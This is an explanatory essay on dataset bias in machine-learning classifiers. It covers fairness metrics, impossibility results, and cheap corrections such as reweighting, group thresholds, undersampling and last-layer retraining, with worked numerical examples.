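# Dataset bias: whether it can be corrected cheaply without loss of performance, and when correction and a bias audit should be mandatory

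## What is dataset bias, and what would count as fixing it cheaply?

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the people or facts its users later apply it to. A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Each example usually pairs features of a person (age, occupation, working hours) with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict, such as whether the person repaid a loan. When the examples misrepresent one group, or the labels are wrong more often for that group, the model's predictions about its members tend to be distorted too. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals act on such predictions, so the distortion can lead them to deny someone a loan or a course of treatment.

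Most concern about dataset bias involves protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral problem. Computer scientists have published corrections since the late 2000s, and some are very simple, such as giving certain training examples more weight or setting a different cut-off score for each group. On one view, these corrections remove much of the unequal treatment with almost no loss of accuracy, which would leave little excuse for using a model without them. Testing that view requires careful definitions, because "bias", "remove" and "cheaply" can each mean several things.

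### How bias gets into data

A dataset can hold too few examples of a group. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, blame a shortage of women in the training data for the bias of Amazon's recruitment tool, which favoured male candidates. Training minimizes a model's average error, so the model fits the most common kind of person best. A group can also be over-represented among the bad cases, such as fraud. The Dutch tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefit to check for fraud, and thousands of parents faced false accusations. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair*, note that the training data relied heavily on tips from the public. They think it plausible that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens who had done the same thing, in which case the data held too many foreign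 fraudsters and too few Dutch ones.

Labels can measure the wrong thing. A widely used US health-care algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but its designers trained it to predict the cost of care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than white patients with the same risk score.

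Labels can also accurately record unfair decisions. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) imagine an employment bureau that trains a matching model on its own files, counting a match as successful if the company hired the applicant. If companies favoured white men for senior posts, the model learns to do the same. Training on more files from the same companies would only reinforce this preference.

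Finally, a feature can predict the label by accident. In another of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios, researchers survey patients in different regions with vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious, and the interviewer who covers Eindhoven is quicker than the others to answer yes. A model trained on the survey will treat living in Eindhoven as a sign of anxiety, which helps it predict the survey's answers but not those recorded when someone else asks the questions.

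These routes don't seem to matter equally. Ceccon (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied three kinds of data bias separately and together, and found that under-representation leads to less discrimination than people usually assume. Biased labels do far more damage when they occur together with proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected attribute. The easy remedy most people would think of first, collecting more records from the under-represented group, may therefore help less than they expect.

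### The Adult dataset

Much of the evidence on corrections comes from the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people by 14 features and labels whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the dataset to a 1994 US survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used it. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women have the high-income label.

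Whether that gap is a bias depends on the use. The labels are a roughly accurate record of who earned what in 1994, but researchers often use the file as a stand-in for lending data. In the running example in AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), for instance, a bank lends to people its model predicts to be high earners. Income is a poor proxy for repayment, so the bank may turn away women who would have repaid.

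A model trained on Adult learns the gap because being a man, or having features that correlate with being a man, helps predict the label. Kamiran and Calders measured a gap between the sexes of 19.45 percentage points in the labels. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of simple questions, and found a gap of 16.48 points in its predictions. When they deleted the sex column and trained again, the gap was 16.65 points.

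Deletion fails here because other columns still reveal the person's sex. One records family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result for three types of model. Removing the sex column hardly changed the gap or the accuracy. Discarding about half the men, so that the models trained on equal numbers of each sex, also changed little.

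Deleting the column sometimes helps. On a Dutch census dataset, it roughly halved the gap in Kamiran and Calders's decision tree, from 34.91 points to 17.92. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) covers four public-policy problems. Deleting the column helped somewhat in two, did nothing in a third (housing safety), and made the models slightly less fair in the fourth (the mental health of prison inmates). A developer can't know in advance which result they will get.

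Comparing accuracy between groups doesn't reveal the problem. Ding and colleagues report that a standard model trained on the Adult dataset is correct for 85% of people overall and 92.7% of women. But labelling every woman a low earner would be correct for 89% of them, so the higher accuracy for women doesn't show that the model works better for them.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers therefore count the kinds of right and wrong decision in each group. Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 men and 100 women, with these invented results:

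| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model accepts | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, model refuses | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, model accepts | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, model refuses | 40 | 76 |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 50% for men and 20% for women.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. The model accepts 50% of men and 20% of women, so it fails. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is 0.4, which fails the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that the ratio should be at least 0.8. Besse and colleagues trace this rule to a California employment commission in 1971. US federal hiring guidelines also contain it, but according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the federal employment regulator has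 sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines.

Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of people who merit the favourable decision in each group. The model accepts 40 of the 50 men who would repay and 16 of the 20 women who would repay, which is 80% of each, so it passes. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of people who would default that get the loan. The model gives loans to 10 of the 50 men who would default (20%) and 4 of the 80 women who would default (5%), so it fails again.

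Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed both of these conditions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was the wrong requirement. It would rule out a perfect model, which would accept exactly the 50 men and 20 women who would repay. Their argument is convincing where the labels are sound. Where the labels result from unfair decisions, there is little merit in agreeing with them, and demographic parity's main advantage is that it doesn't use them.

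Whether a model seems more or less biased than its data can also depend on whether we subtract one group's rate from the other's or divide them. Kamiran and Calders subtracted, and found a smaller gap in their model's predictions than in the labels. Besse and colleagues divided, and found that their models' impact ratios for women were worse than the 0.36 in the labels. Both can be right, because a model that predicts a high income for 25% of men and 8.5% of women has a gap of 16.5 points, which is smaller than the gap in the data, and an impact ratio of 0.34, which is worse.

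### Why "fixed" means fixed on a chosen measure

The invented model has one more property: 80% of the people it accepts do repay, among men and women alike. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this has to clash with equalized odds. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of accepted people who repay, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then in any group

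FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different p, their FPRs must differ. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the men above and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the women. The bank could equalize the odds by accepting 16 of the women who would default instead of 4, but then only half the women it accepted would repay. Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so if the groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their acceptance rates match only if TPR equals FPR, which means the model accepts people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate.

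This was the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart both statements can be true. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for probability scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a score cannot mean the same probability in each group and also have the same average across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. These conditions can hold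 approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. No correction method can avoid this limit, so a developer who reports having fixed a model's bias has fixed it on some measure and has probably left another one unequal.

### Four meanings of "cheap"

The usual meaning is little lost accuracy. The accuracy cost of a correction is the performance of the uncorrected model minus that of the corrected one, on a stated measure and test set. Kamiran and Calders cut their decision tree's gap on Adult from 16.48 points to 3.32 by duplicating some borderline training records and dropping others, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. A loss of 1.75 points looks trivial. But a program that calls everyone a low earner already scores about 76%, so the correction used up nearly a fifth of what the model had added. The figure also depends on where the line between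 high and low income falls. Ding and colleagues moved it and found that removing the gap cost significantly more accuracy near $25,000 than near $50,000, which means that the field's favourite test has a rather flattering cut-off. The performance measure matters too. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried 17 correction methods, the share of cases with a significant loss ran from 42% to 66%, depending on the measure. (Errors in the test labels can distort the figure further.)

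A correction can also require little computation. Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained model's decisions by solving a small optimization problem with four unknowns, without retraining the model. But their method requires each applicant's protected attribute at the time of the decision, and many organizations don't record it.

Correcting dataset bias can take a lot of data and labour, even when accuracy holds up. The AIhub article describes a method that balances a dataset by adding records, and reports no significant loss of performance on three standard datasets. Balancing the COMPAS data exactly took more than 182,000 new records. Balancing it approximately took about 11,600, which someone still has to find or generate.

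Correcting bias can also have side effects on other groups or on the model's other abilities. Besse and colleagues lowered the cut-off score for women on the Adult dataset until the impact ratio reached about 0.8. Overall accuracy fell only modestly, but the number of women wrongly predicted to be high earners clearly rose. This increase was unavoidable because only about 11% of women in the data have a high income. If a model predicts a high income for 25% of men, a ratio of 0.8 means predicting one for 20% of women, so at least 9 in every 20 of those predictions are wrong. If a lender used the model, such a mistake could give a woman a welcome chance or a debt she can't repay.

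### The claim in two parts

The case for cheap correction combines an empirical claim with a normative one. The empirical claim is that cheap corrections, which need little computation and no new model design, remove much of the unequal treatment with little loss of performance. The normative claim is that some uses of a model must not go ahead without correction, or without a bias audit (a documented test of results by group that can delay or change the release).

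Whether bias can be corrected with little loss of performance is a separate question from whether correction should be mandatory, though people often treat the second as following from the first. Kamiran and Calders, who made an early version of the case for mandatory correction, kept the questions separate. They argued that anti-discrimination law makes it illegal to train an ordinary model on discriminatory records and use it uncorrected, and they accepted that complying might reduce accuracy. One of their examples is car insurance. Men have more accidents, so a driver's sex helps to predict claims, yet in 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less. There can therefore be a duty to correct bias even when correction reduces accuracy. Showing that correction causes little loss of performance mostly removes an excuse for not doing it, and leaves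 open which gaps anyone has a duty to close.

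## Which light-touch corrections exist, and how does each work?

Light-touch corrections take little computation and design work. The corrections published most often aren't especially light-touch, because they alter the training procedure, which usually adds settings to tune. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on correcting models that classify people from tables of data. Of these, 212 altered the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal results, 123 altered the training data, and 56 altered a trained model's outputs. (Some did more than one.) Most of the methods below leave the training procedure unchanged and alter the data before training or the decisions after it.

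### Reweighting the training data

Kamiran and Calders's reweighting method keeps every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. The weight depends only on the person's group and label:

w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

Each combination of group and label gets a weight equal to the share of records that would have it if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. A combination that is rarer than expected therefore gets a weight above 1.

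Suppose a dataset describes 600 men and 400 women, and high earners make up 31% of the men (186) and 11% of the women (44), the same rates as in the Adult dataset. Overall, 23% of people are high earners, so if sex and income were unrelated, high-earning men would make up 0.6 × 0.23, or 13.8%, of the records. They actually make up 18.6%, so each of their records gets a weight of 0.138/0.186, or about 0.74.

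| | Records | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 186 | 138 | 0.74 |
| Men, low income | 414 | 462 | 1.12 |
| Women, high income | 44 | 92 | 2.09 |
| Women, low income | 356 | 308 | 0.87 |

After weighting, high earners count as 138 of the 600 men and 92 of the 400 women, or 23% of each group. This removes the gap in the training data and leaves the overall share of high earners unchanged.

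Calculating the weights takes almost no time and requires no tuning. AIF360, an open toolkit of bias corrections, includes the code. The developer needs to know the sex of everyone in the training data, but a bank using the model doesn't need to know a new applicant's sex.

Balanced training data don't guarantee balanced predictions. Long working hours still predict a high income after reweighting, so if more men than women work long hours, the model will predict a high income for more men than women. In Kamiran and Calders's tests on the Adult dataset, reweighting kept accuracy high but generally gave a worse combination of accuracy and equality than two of their other methods, which concentrate on borderline cases.

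One of these, called massaging, changes labels. The developer trains a preliminary model to score everyone, then relabels the highest-scoring low-earning women as high earners and the same number of the lowest-scoring high-earning men as low earners. The number of swaps is the gap between the groups multiplied by the two group sizes and divided by the total. In the example that is 0.2 × 600 × 400/1,000, or 48, which again leaves 138 high-earning men and 92 high-earning women. This is a drastic change if the labels were right. The other method, preferential sampling, duplicates and drops borderline records without changing any labels. It sharply cut the decision tree's gap on Adult.

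### Balancing the groups

A developer can also balance a dataset by undersampling, which discards records at random until every combination of group and label has as few records as the smallest one. In the example, this means keeping 44 records of each kind, or 176 out of 1,000. Half of each sex in the remaining records are high earners, so the model will predict too many high incomes unless the developer adjusts it afterwards. Oversampling duplicates the rarer records instead, but neural networks tend to memorize the copies.

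Undersampling works surprisingly well for a method that discards data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested it on two image datasets and two text datasets. One of the image datasets, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the model has to tell whether the person has blond hair. The training data include 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, so a model can do well by treating being male as evidence against blond hair. To expose this, the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute that the model classifies least accurately. Undersampling kept only 5,548 of the 162,770 photographs, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.6%.

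Across the four datasets, ordinary training averaged 73.5% on this measure and undersampling averaged 78.8%. The best method tested, group distributionally robust optimization, averaged 80.5%. It continually adjusts training to give more weight to the groups with the largest errors, and it took about seven times as long to run. Its whole lead over undersampling came from one dataset, in which the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. On the other three, undersampling did about as well or slightly better.

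In *Bias Mimicking*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022) tried to get the benefit of balancing without losing data. Their method makes one reduced copy of the dataset for each label. In the income example, the first copy keeps all 230 high earners, 81% of whom are men. It then drops low-earning women until the low earners are also 81% men, which leaves 414 low-earning men and 98 low-earning women. In this copy, 31% of each sex are high earners. The second copy keeps all 770 low earners and drops high-earning men until 51 are left, so that 11% of each sex are high earners. Sex doesn't predict income in either copy, and every record appears in at least one of them.

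Working out which records to keep takes seconds. The developer then trains a single neural network on both copies, with a separate output for each. Finally, the developer trains a new output layer on the full original data, with the rest of the network frozen so that it can't relearn the bias.

On four image tasks, Bias Mimicking raised average accuracy on the under-represented combinations from 69.2% to 87.0%, and group distributionally robust optimization raised it to 85.8%. Undersampling was competitive on hair colour but barely helped on animal and vehicle pictures where the misleading cue was whether the picture was in colour (83.7%, against 82.8% with no correction). Qraitem and colleagues suggest that undersampling is enough when data are plentiful and the task is easy.

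Bias Mimicking still needs some examples of every combination. If the income data contained no high-earning women, the first copy would contain no women at all.

### Removing the most harmful records

Undersampling removes records at random from the larger groups, although some of them probably do much more harm than others. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, try to find the harmful ones. Their method requires a validation set, which is a smaller set of examples held back from training, with a group label on each example. It has four steps:

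1. Estimate how much each training record raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer for each validation example.
2. Average these effects within each group.
3. Combine the group averages into one score per training record, giving more weight to groups on which the model does badly.
4. Delete the records with negative scores and retrain.

They tested this on a version of CelebA in which the model classifies people as young or old. The training set had 40,000 photographs of young women and old men, but only 10,000 of old women and young men. Deleting about 10,000 chosen photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. Undersampling, which balances the data by deleting 30,000 photographs, reached 68.5%.

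Many photographs in the most harmful categories were mislabelled, such as platinum-blond hair recorded as grey. Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing these errors, so it is worth checking what the method deletes.

Data selection is the most demanding of the six corrections. The estimates in the first step are noisy, so Jain and colleagues follow the usual practice of training 100 models and averaging the results. This is affordable for a small image classifier but expensive for a large model. However, the developer only has to do the work once, and the final model's design doesn't change.

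### Retraining the last layer

The earlier layers of a neural network turn its input into features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach a decision. If a network relies on a misleading feature, it might never have learned the right one, or it might have learned both and given the misleading one too much weight. The second problem takes much less work to fix.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a misleading cue has often learned the relevant features too. They used Waterbirds, an existing dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird's habitat in 95% of the training images, and the rarest group, or combination of bird and background, appears in only 56 of the 4,795. A network trained in the ordinary way had an accuracy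 of 73.8% on its worst group. When the same network was tested on birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognize the birds almost as well.

One correction freezes every layer of the model except the last, then refits that layer on a small set of held-back examples with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and takes minutes on a single graphics processor even for large image models. The examples should be new, because refitting on the original training data works considerably less well.

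The size of the held-back set also seems to matter. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, last-layer retraining beat data selection on Waterbirds (89.0% against 87.2%) but lost on the young-or-old task (70.4% against 75.6%). Waterbirds has more examples of the worst group in its validation set (133) than in its training set (56). Last-layer retraining fits the model directly to those validation examples, so a developer with fewer of them wouldn't have the same advantage.

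The method also fails if the network never learned the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked pictures of handwritten digits on top of pictures of cars and trucks, pairing each digit with one type of vehicle. When the pairing had no exceptions, the network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to tell them apart reliably. When just 1% of the training pictures broke the pairing, it learned enough. The method also can't be used as is on many models that score people from tables of data, because they are collections of decision trees and have no last layer to retrain.

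### Setting a separate threshold for each group

Where a model produces a score, Hardt and colleagues' correction gives each group its own threshold, the score above which an organization accepts people.

Suppose a clinic has 100 places on a care programme. In group A, 200 people need a place, and in group B, 100 do. The clinic ranks everyone by a model's score and takes the top 100.

| | Places for A | In need | Recall in A | Places for B | In need | Recall in B |
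|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80 | 60 | 30% | 20 | 14 | 14% |
| Separate thresholds | 62 | 49 | 24.5% | 38 | 24 | 24% |

Recall is the share of people in need who get a place. With the same threshold for both groups, a person in need is about twice as likely to get a place in group A as in group B. If the clinic raises the threshold for A and lowers it for B until 18 places have moved from A to B, recall is about 24% in both groups, which nearly satisfies equal opportunity. Precision, the share of places that go to people in need, falls from 74% to 73%.

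The loss is small because the people who lose places and those who gain them have similar rates of need. Of the 18 people in group A who lose a place, 11 are in need, compared with 10 of the 18 in group B who gain one. The programme reaches only one fewer person in need, but the correction still harms the 11 people in need who lose their places.

Equal opportunity requires only one fixed threshold per group. Equalized odds is harder because false positive rates must match as well, and one threshold per group may not be enough to achieve both. Hardt and colleagues solve this by adding randomness. A group can have two thresholds, so that everyone above the upper one is accepted, everyone below the lower one is refused, and a weighted coin toss decides the cases in between. The resulting error rates, which are the same for all groups, can be no better than the score allows for the group it predicts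 worst.

A bank might find it hard to explain to an applicant that it refused a loan on a coin toss. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) provide a version of threshold adjustment that lets error rates differ between groups by a chosen amount. In one of their examples, allowing a difference of five percentage points made the coin toss unnecessary. They also found that one well-known method that alters the training procedure took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model. Adjusting thresholds avoids this extra training time.

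Kamiran and Calders ruled out separate thresholds for each group because the organization would have to know each person's group when it decides. They thought it was contradictory to use a protected attribute to stop a decision from depending on that attribute, and they worried about legal liability. The contradiction seems to me less serious than they thought when the score works worse for one group, but the legal concern is valid, and whether separate thresholds are legal depends on the country and the use.

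### Choosing a better label

If the label measures the wrong thing, the developer can train the model to predict something else. The best-known case is a US health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of care. Health systems use commercial algorithms of this kind, which affect millions of people, to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used signs of uncontrolled illness to show that Black patients were sicker than their scores from one such algorithm implied. They traced the lower spending on these patients to unequal access to care.

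Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The other corrections could easily miss a problem like this. Suppose two patients, one white and one Black, are equally sick, but their care cost $10,000 and $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the white patient as needier. If the developer checks the model against cost, it makes no errors for either group, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, and the developer has no reason to move a threshold. Reweighting would weaken the link between race and cost and probably send more help to Black patients, but within each group the model would still rank patients by expense rather than sickness.

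Changing the label takes little computation, because the developer trains the same kind of model on a different column of the data. Finding a suitable column is harder. A count of each patient's chronic illnesses is closer to the patient's need for care than a hospital bill is, but someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record, so a better label can still contain a milder form of the same bias. Noticing that cost and need differ also takes knowledge of the field, which no toolkit can supply.

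### Which corrections need group labels

An organization that holds few or no records of protected attributes can use only some of these corrections.

| Correction | On all training records | On a smaller held-back set | On each new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | No | No |
| Balancing by group, including Bias Mimicking | Yes | To choose settings | No |
| Data selection | No | Yes | No |
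| Last-layer retraining | No | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better label | No | No | No |

Group labels may matter most when choosing between models. Developers usually train several versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on held-back data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy, without using group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Group labels on the training records made less difference. Giving more weight to the rarer classes, without group labels in training, still raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%. For an organization with a limited budget, this suggests collecting protected attributes for a few thousand people and using them to choose and test the model.

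Some methods try to work without group labels. Jain and colleagues have a version of data selection that looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on an unusual set of training records, and treats those examples as a group. It reached 76.0% on the young-or-old task, about the same as the version with labels. But they point out that the problem has no general solution. Unless a model is perfect, one can always define a group made up only of its mistakes, so a method without labels has to guess which groups people care about.

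Changing the label in the health-care algorithm wouldn't have required data on patients' race in training or in use. But the researchers needed that data to discover that the label was wrong, because the disparity appeared only when they compared Black and white patients with the same score.

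## Why would a correction cost accuracy, and when should it cost nothing?

A correction that changes nobody's result has no effect, so its cost depends on which decisions it changes and how good those decisions were. Suppose first that they were as good as possible. A bank knows each applicant's true probability p of repaying, given everything on file, and accepts anyone with p above 0.5. Accepting an applicant with p = 0.7 is the right decision 70% of the time. If a correction makes the bank refuse that applicant, the decision is right only 30% of the time, so expected accuracy on that case falls by 0.4. In general, reversing a decision costs |2p − 1|, which gives

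accuracy cost = share of decisions changed × average |2p − 1| among the people affected.

If a correction changes 2% of decisions, all for people with p between 0.45 and 0.55, it loses at most 0.1 in expected accuracy on each. The overall loss is at most 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If the same 2% had p = 0.9, the loss would be 1.6 points. The clinic's separate thresholds lost little accuracy because they changed decisions for people with p near 0.5.

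A sensible correction changes the decisions closest to the cutoff first, so each further reduction in the gap loses more accuracy. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that closing half of a gap in acceptance rates never loses more than half as much accuracy as closing all of it. They also allowed for some mistakes being worse than others. If a default loses the bank four times what a good loan earns, the bank should require a repayment probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Changing decisions near 0.8 then loses the least money, so the loss of accuracy can be a poor guide to the loss of money.

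### Correlation between group and outcome

The number of decisions that must change depends on how strongly group membership correlates with the outcome. In the invented bank data, a perfect model accepts the 50 men and 20 women who would repay. To reach demographic parity, the bank must change 30 of its 200 decisions. Every applicant's probability of repaying, p, is 0 or 1, so each change is a certain mistake and accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. The loss would be 5 points if 40 women would repay, and zero if 50 would. Equal opportunity doesn't reduce accuracy in any of these cases, because a perfect model already satisfies it.

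Menon and Williamson extended this to imperfect models by comparing each person's probability of the good outcome with their probability of belonging to a particular group. If the same people score high on both, the most accurate model accepts that group far more often, and closing the gap means reversing decisions far from the cutoff. If the two probabilities are unrelated, the most accurate model is already close to parity, and correcting the remaining gap reduces accuracy only slightly. The loss is also small if applicants' features barely reveal their group.

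They showed that the best possible correction for demographic parity raises the cutoff for people who probably belong to the favoured group and lowers it for the others. When the bank knows everyone's group, this becomes one fixed threshold per group. So in this setting, one of the simplest corrections is also the best, and no more sophisticated algorithm can avoid the remaining loss of accuracy. But the setting is very idealized because it assumes that the bank knows the true probabilities and that the labels are correct.

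### Models that can still improve

Real models estimate p from limited data and features, often badly. Many therefore lie inside the accuracy-fairness frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor the chosen fairness measure can improve without the other getting worse. A developer whose model lies inside the frontier can improve both. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) criticize researchers in this field for presuming that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed, even though these researchers state their mathematical assumptions much more carefully.

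An analyst can test whether a particular model lies inside the frontier. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, start from the hypothesis that no permitted alternative is both fairer and at least as accurate for each group. The analyst splits the data in two, uses one part to find a promising alternative, and checks on the other part whether its advantage is larger than chance would explain. The analyst repeats this over several splits and uses the median result, because a single split could favor the alternative by chance, and someone who wanted a certain answer could keep splitting until it appeared.

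They applied the test to the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied and rejected the hypothesis, finding that large improvements in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy. They couldn't establish the reverse, that large improvements in accuracy were possible without any loss of fairness. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that property tax assessment in the United States also has room to improve in both fairness and accuracy.

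This is good evidence against assuming a trade-off, but weaker evidence for minor corrections, because the better model may need new features or a new design, and moving the thresholds on a poor score doesn't add information to it.

### When the test labels are biased

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. A prejudiced manager records all 50 qualified men as qualified, but only 20 of the 50 qualified women. The records show 70 qualified people when there are 100.

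A model that identifies all 100 differs from the records on 30 women, so it scores 85% against them, while a model that copies the manager scores 100%. Measured against the truth, the first model scores 100% and the second 85%. A correction that turned the second model into the first would therefore appear to lower accuracy by 15 points but would actually raise it by 15.

The bank example had the same recorded rates, 50% and 20%, and parity appeared to reduce accuracy by the same amount, but there the loss was real. Accuracy on the recorded labels can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer needs other evidence about whether the labels are right.

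The correction also has to select qualified women. If the employer accepted 30 more at random from the 80 whom the manager had marked as unqualified, only about 11 of them would be qualified, and true accuracy would fall from 85% to about 81%. Favier and colleagues worked out when a model's scores are good enough to avoid this. If the manager's mistakes depend only on sex and true qualification, a woman's chance of a positive record is always 0.4 times her chance of being qualified, so the ranking among women is still correct, and lowering their threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 undoes the bias exactly. If the manager was especially harsh on mothers, the ranking is wrong too, and no single threshold for women will undo the bias.

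Real datasets rarely include both biased and unbiased labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated the bias. They generated some of the data, and for other tests they treated the COMPAS reoffending labels as true and added bias to them. The fairer models sometimes did worse than an ordinary model when judged against the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but they did better against the unbiased labels, and their lead grew as label bias increased.

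This result held where the true labels were unrelated to group membership. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference in base rates between groups in the COMPAS data, correction reduced accuracy even on the true labels, and it helped only once they had added enough label bias.

Records that leave people out cause a different problem. Suppose the manager's records are accurate but omit 30 of the qualified women. A perfect model accepts 20 of the 70 remaining women (29%) and half the men. If the developer forces equal acceptance rates on these records, the model must accept 35 women, 15 of whom are unqualified. Wick and colleagues saw this kind of overshoot when two corrections that equalized results on skewed training data ended up unfair to the group that had been ahead. A version that equalized results on a representative set of unlabelled people avoided the problem.

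Favier and colleagues proved that the overshoot follows from the type of bias, and found signs that could help a developer tell the types apart. In the prejudiced manager's records, even an outstanding woman has only a 40% chance of a positive label, whereas in records that are accurate but incomplete, she can still be almost certain to have one. These signs are clues at best, because checking for them requires good probability estimates and real bias rarely depends on group and label alone.

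### Recovering the best model from biased data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an equal-opportunity requirement can sometimes recover the best model without clean labels. In their setting, two groups are equally qualified, and the bias affects only the disadvantaged group's records. The features are imperfect, so even the best model is wrong about a share η of each group.

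Suppose η is one third. Then of every nine disadvantaged people whom the best model would accept, six are qualified and three are not. If two thirds of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group are removed from the data, two qualified and three unqualified people remain of those nine. Ordinary training then learns to reject these people too, so it rejects the whole group.

Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejects every qualified person in the disadvantaged group must also reject every qualified person in the other group, which causes far too many errors if that group is large. Write r for the disadvantaged group's share of the population and β for the share of its qualified people who remain in the data. The most accurate model that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the best model for the real population if

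(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

This holds for any amount of missing data if r is below one half and η is below one third. If the data also contain qualified people wrongly marked as unqualified, it is enough that r is at most one quarter and η is below one third.

Which correction works depends on how the data are biased. Blum and Stangl found that their version of reweighting could correct for missing records or wrong labels, but not always for both. Equalized odds worked for missing records but failed for wrong labels, because it counts a mislabelled person as a false positive when the best model rightly accepts them. Demographic parity failed when records were missing, for the reason shown by the example of the 70 women.

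The theorem describes what happens with unlimited data. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended it to arbitrary data distributions and types of model, provided that the most accurate model is fair and robust. This condition is crucial. Blum and Stangl assumed equal base rates, which biased labels can't confirm. Outside evidence sometimes can, and they give the example of alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Without such evidence, the claim that a correction makes a model truly more accurate rests partly on an unconfirmed assumption about how the groups' base rates compare.

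### Many equally accurate models

Even with sound labels and a well-trained model, different sets of decisions may be almost equally accurate. Suppose 10% of a bank's applicants have p between 0.48 and 0.52. The bank could reverse its decisions for all of them and lose at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, a loss that could easily go undetected in a test on 10,000 people. Two models can therefore disagree about a tenth of applicants and appear equally accurate, even though one may accept many more women.

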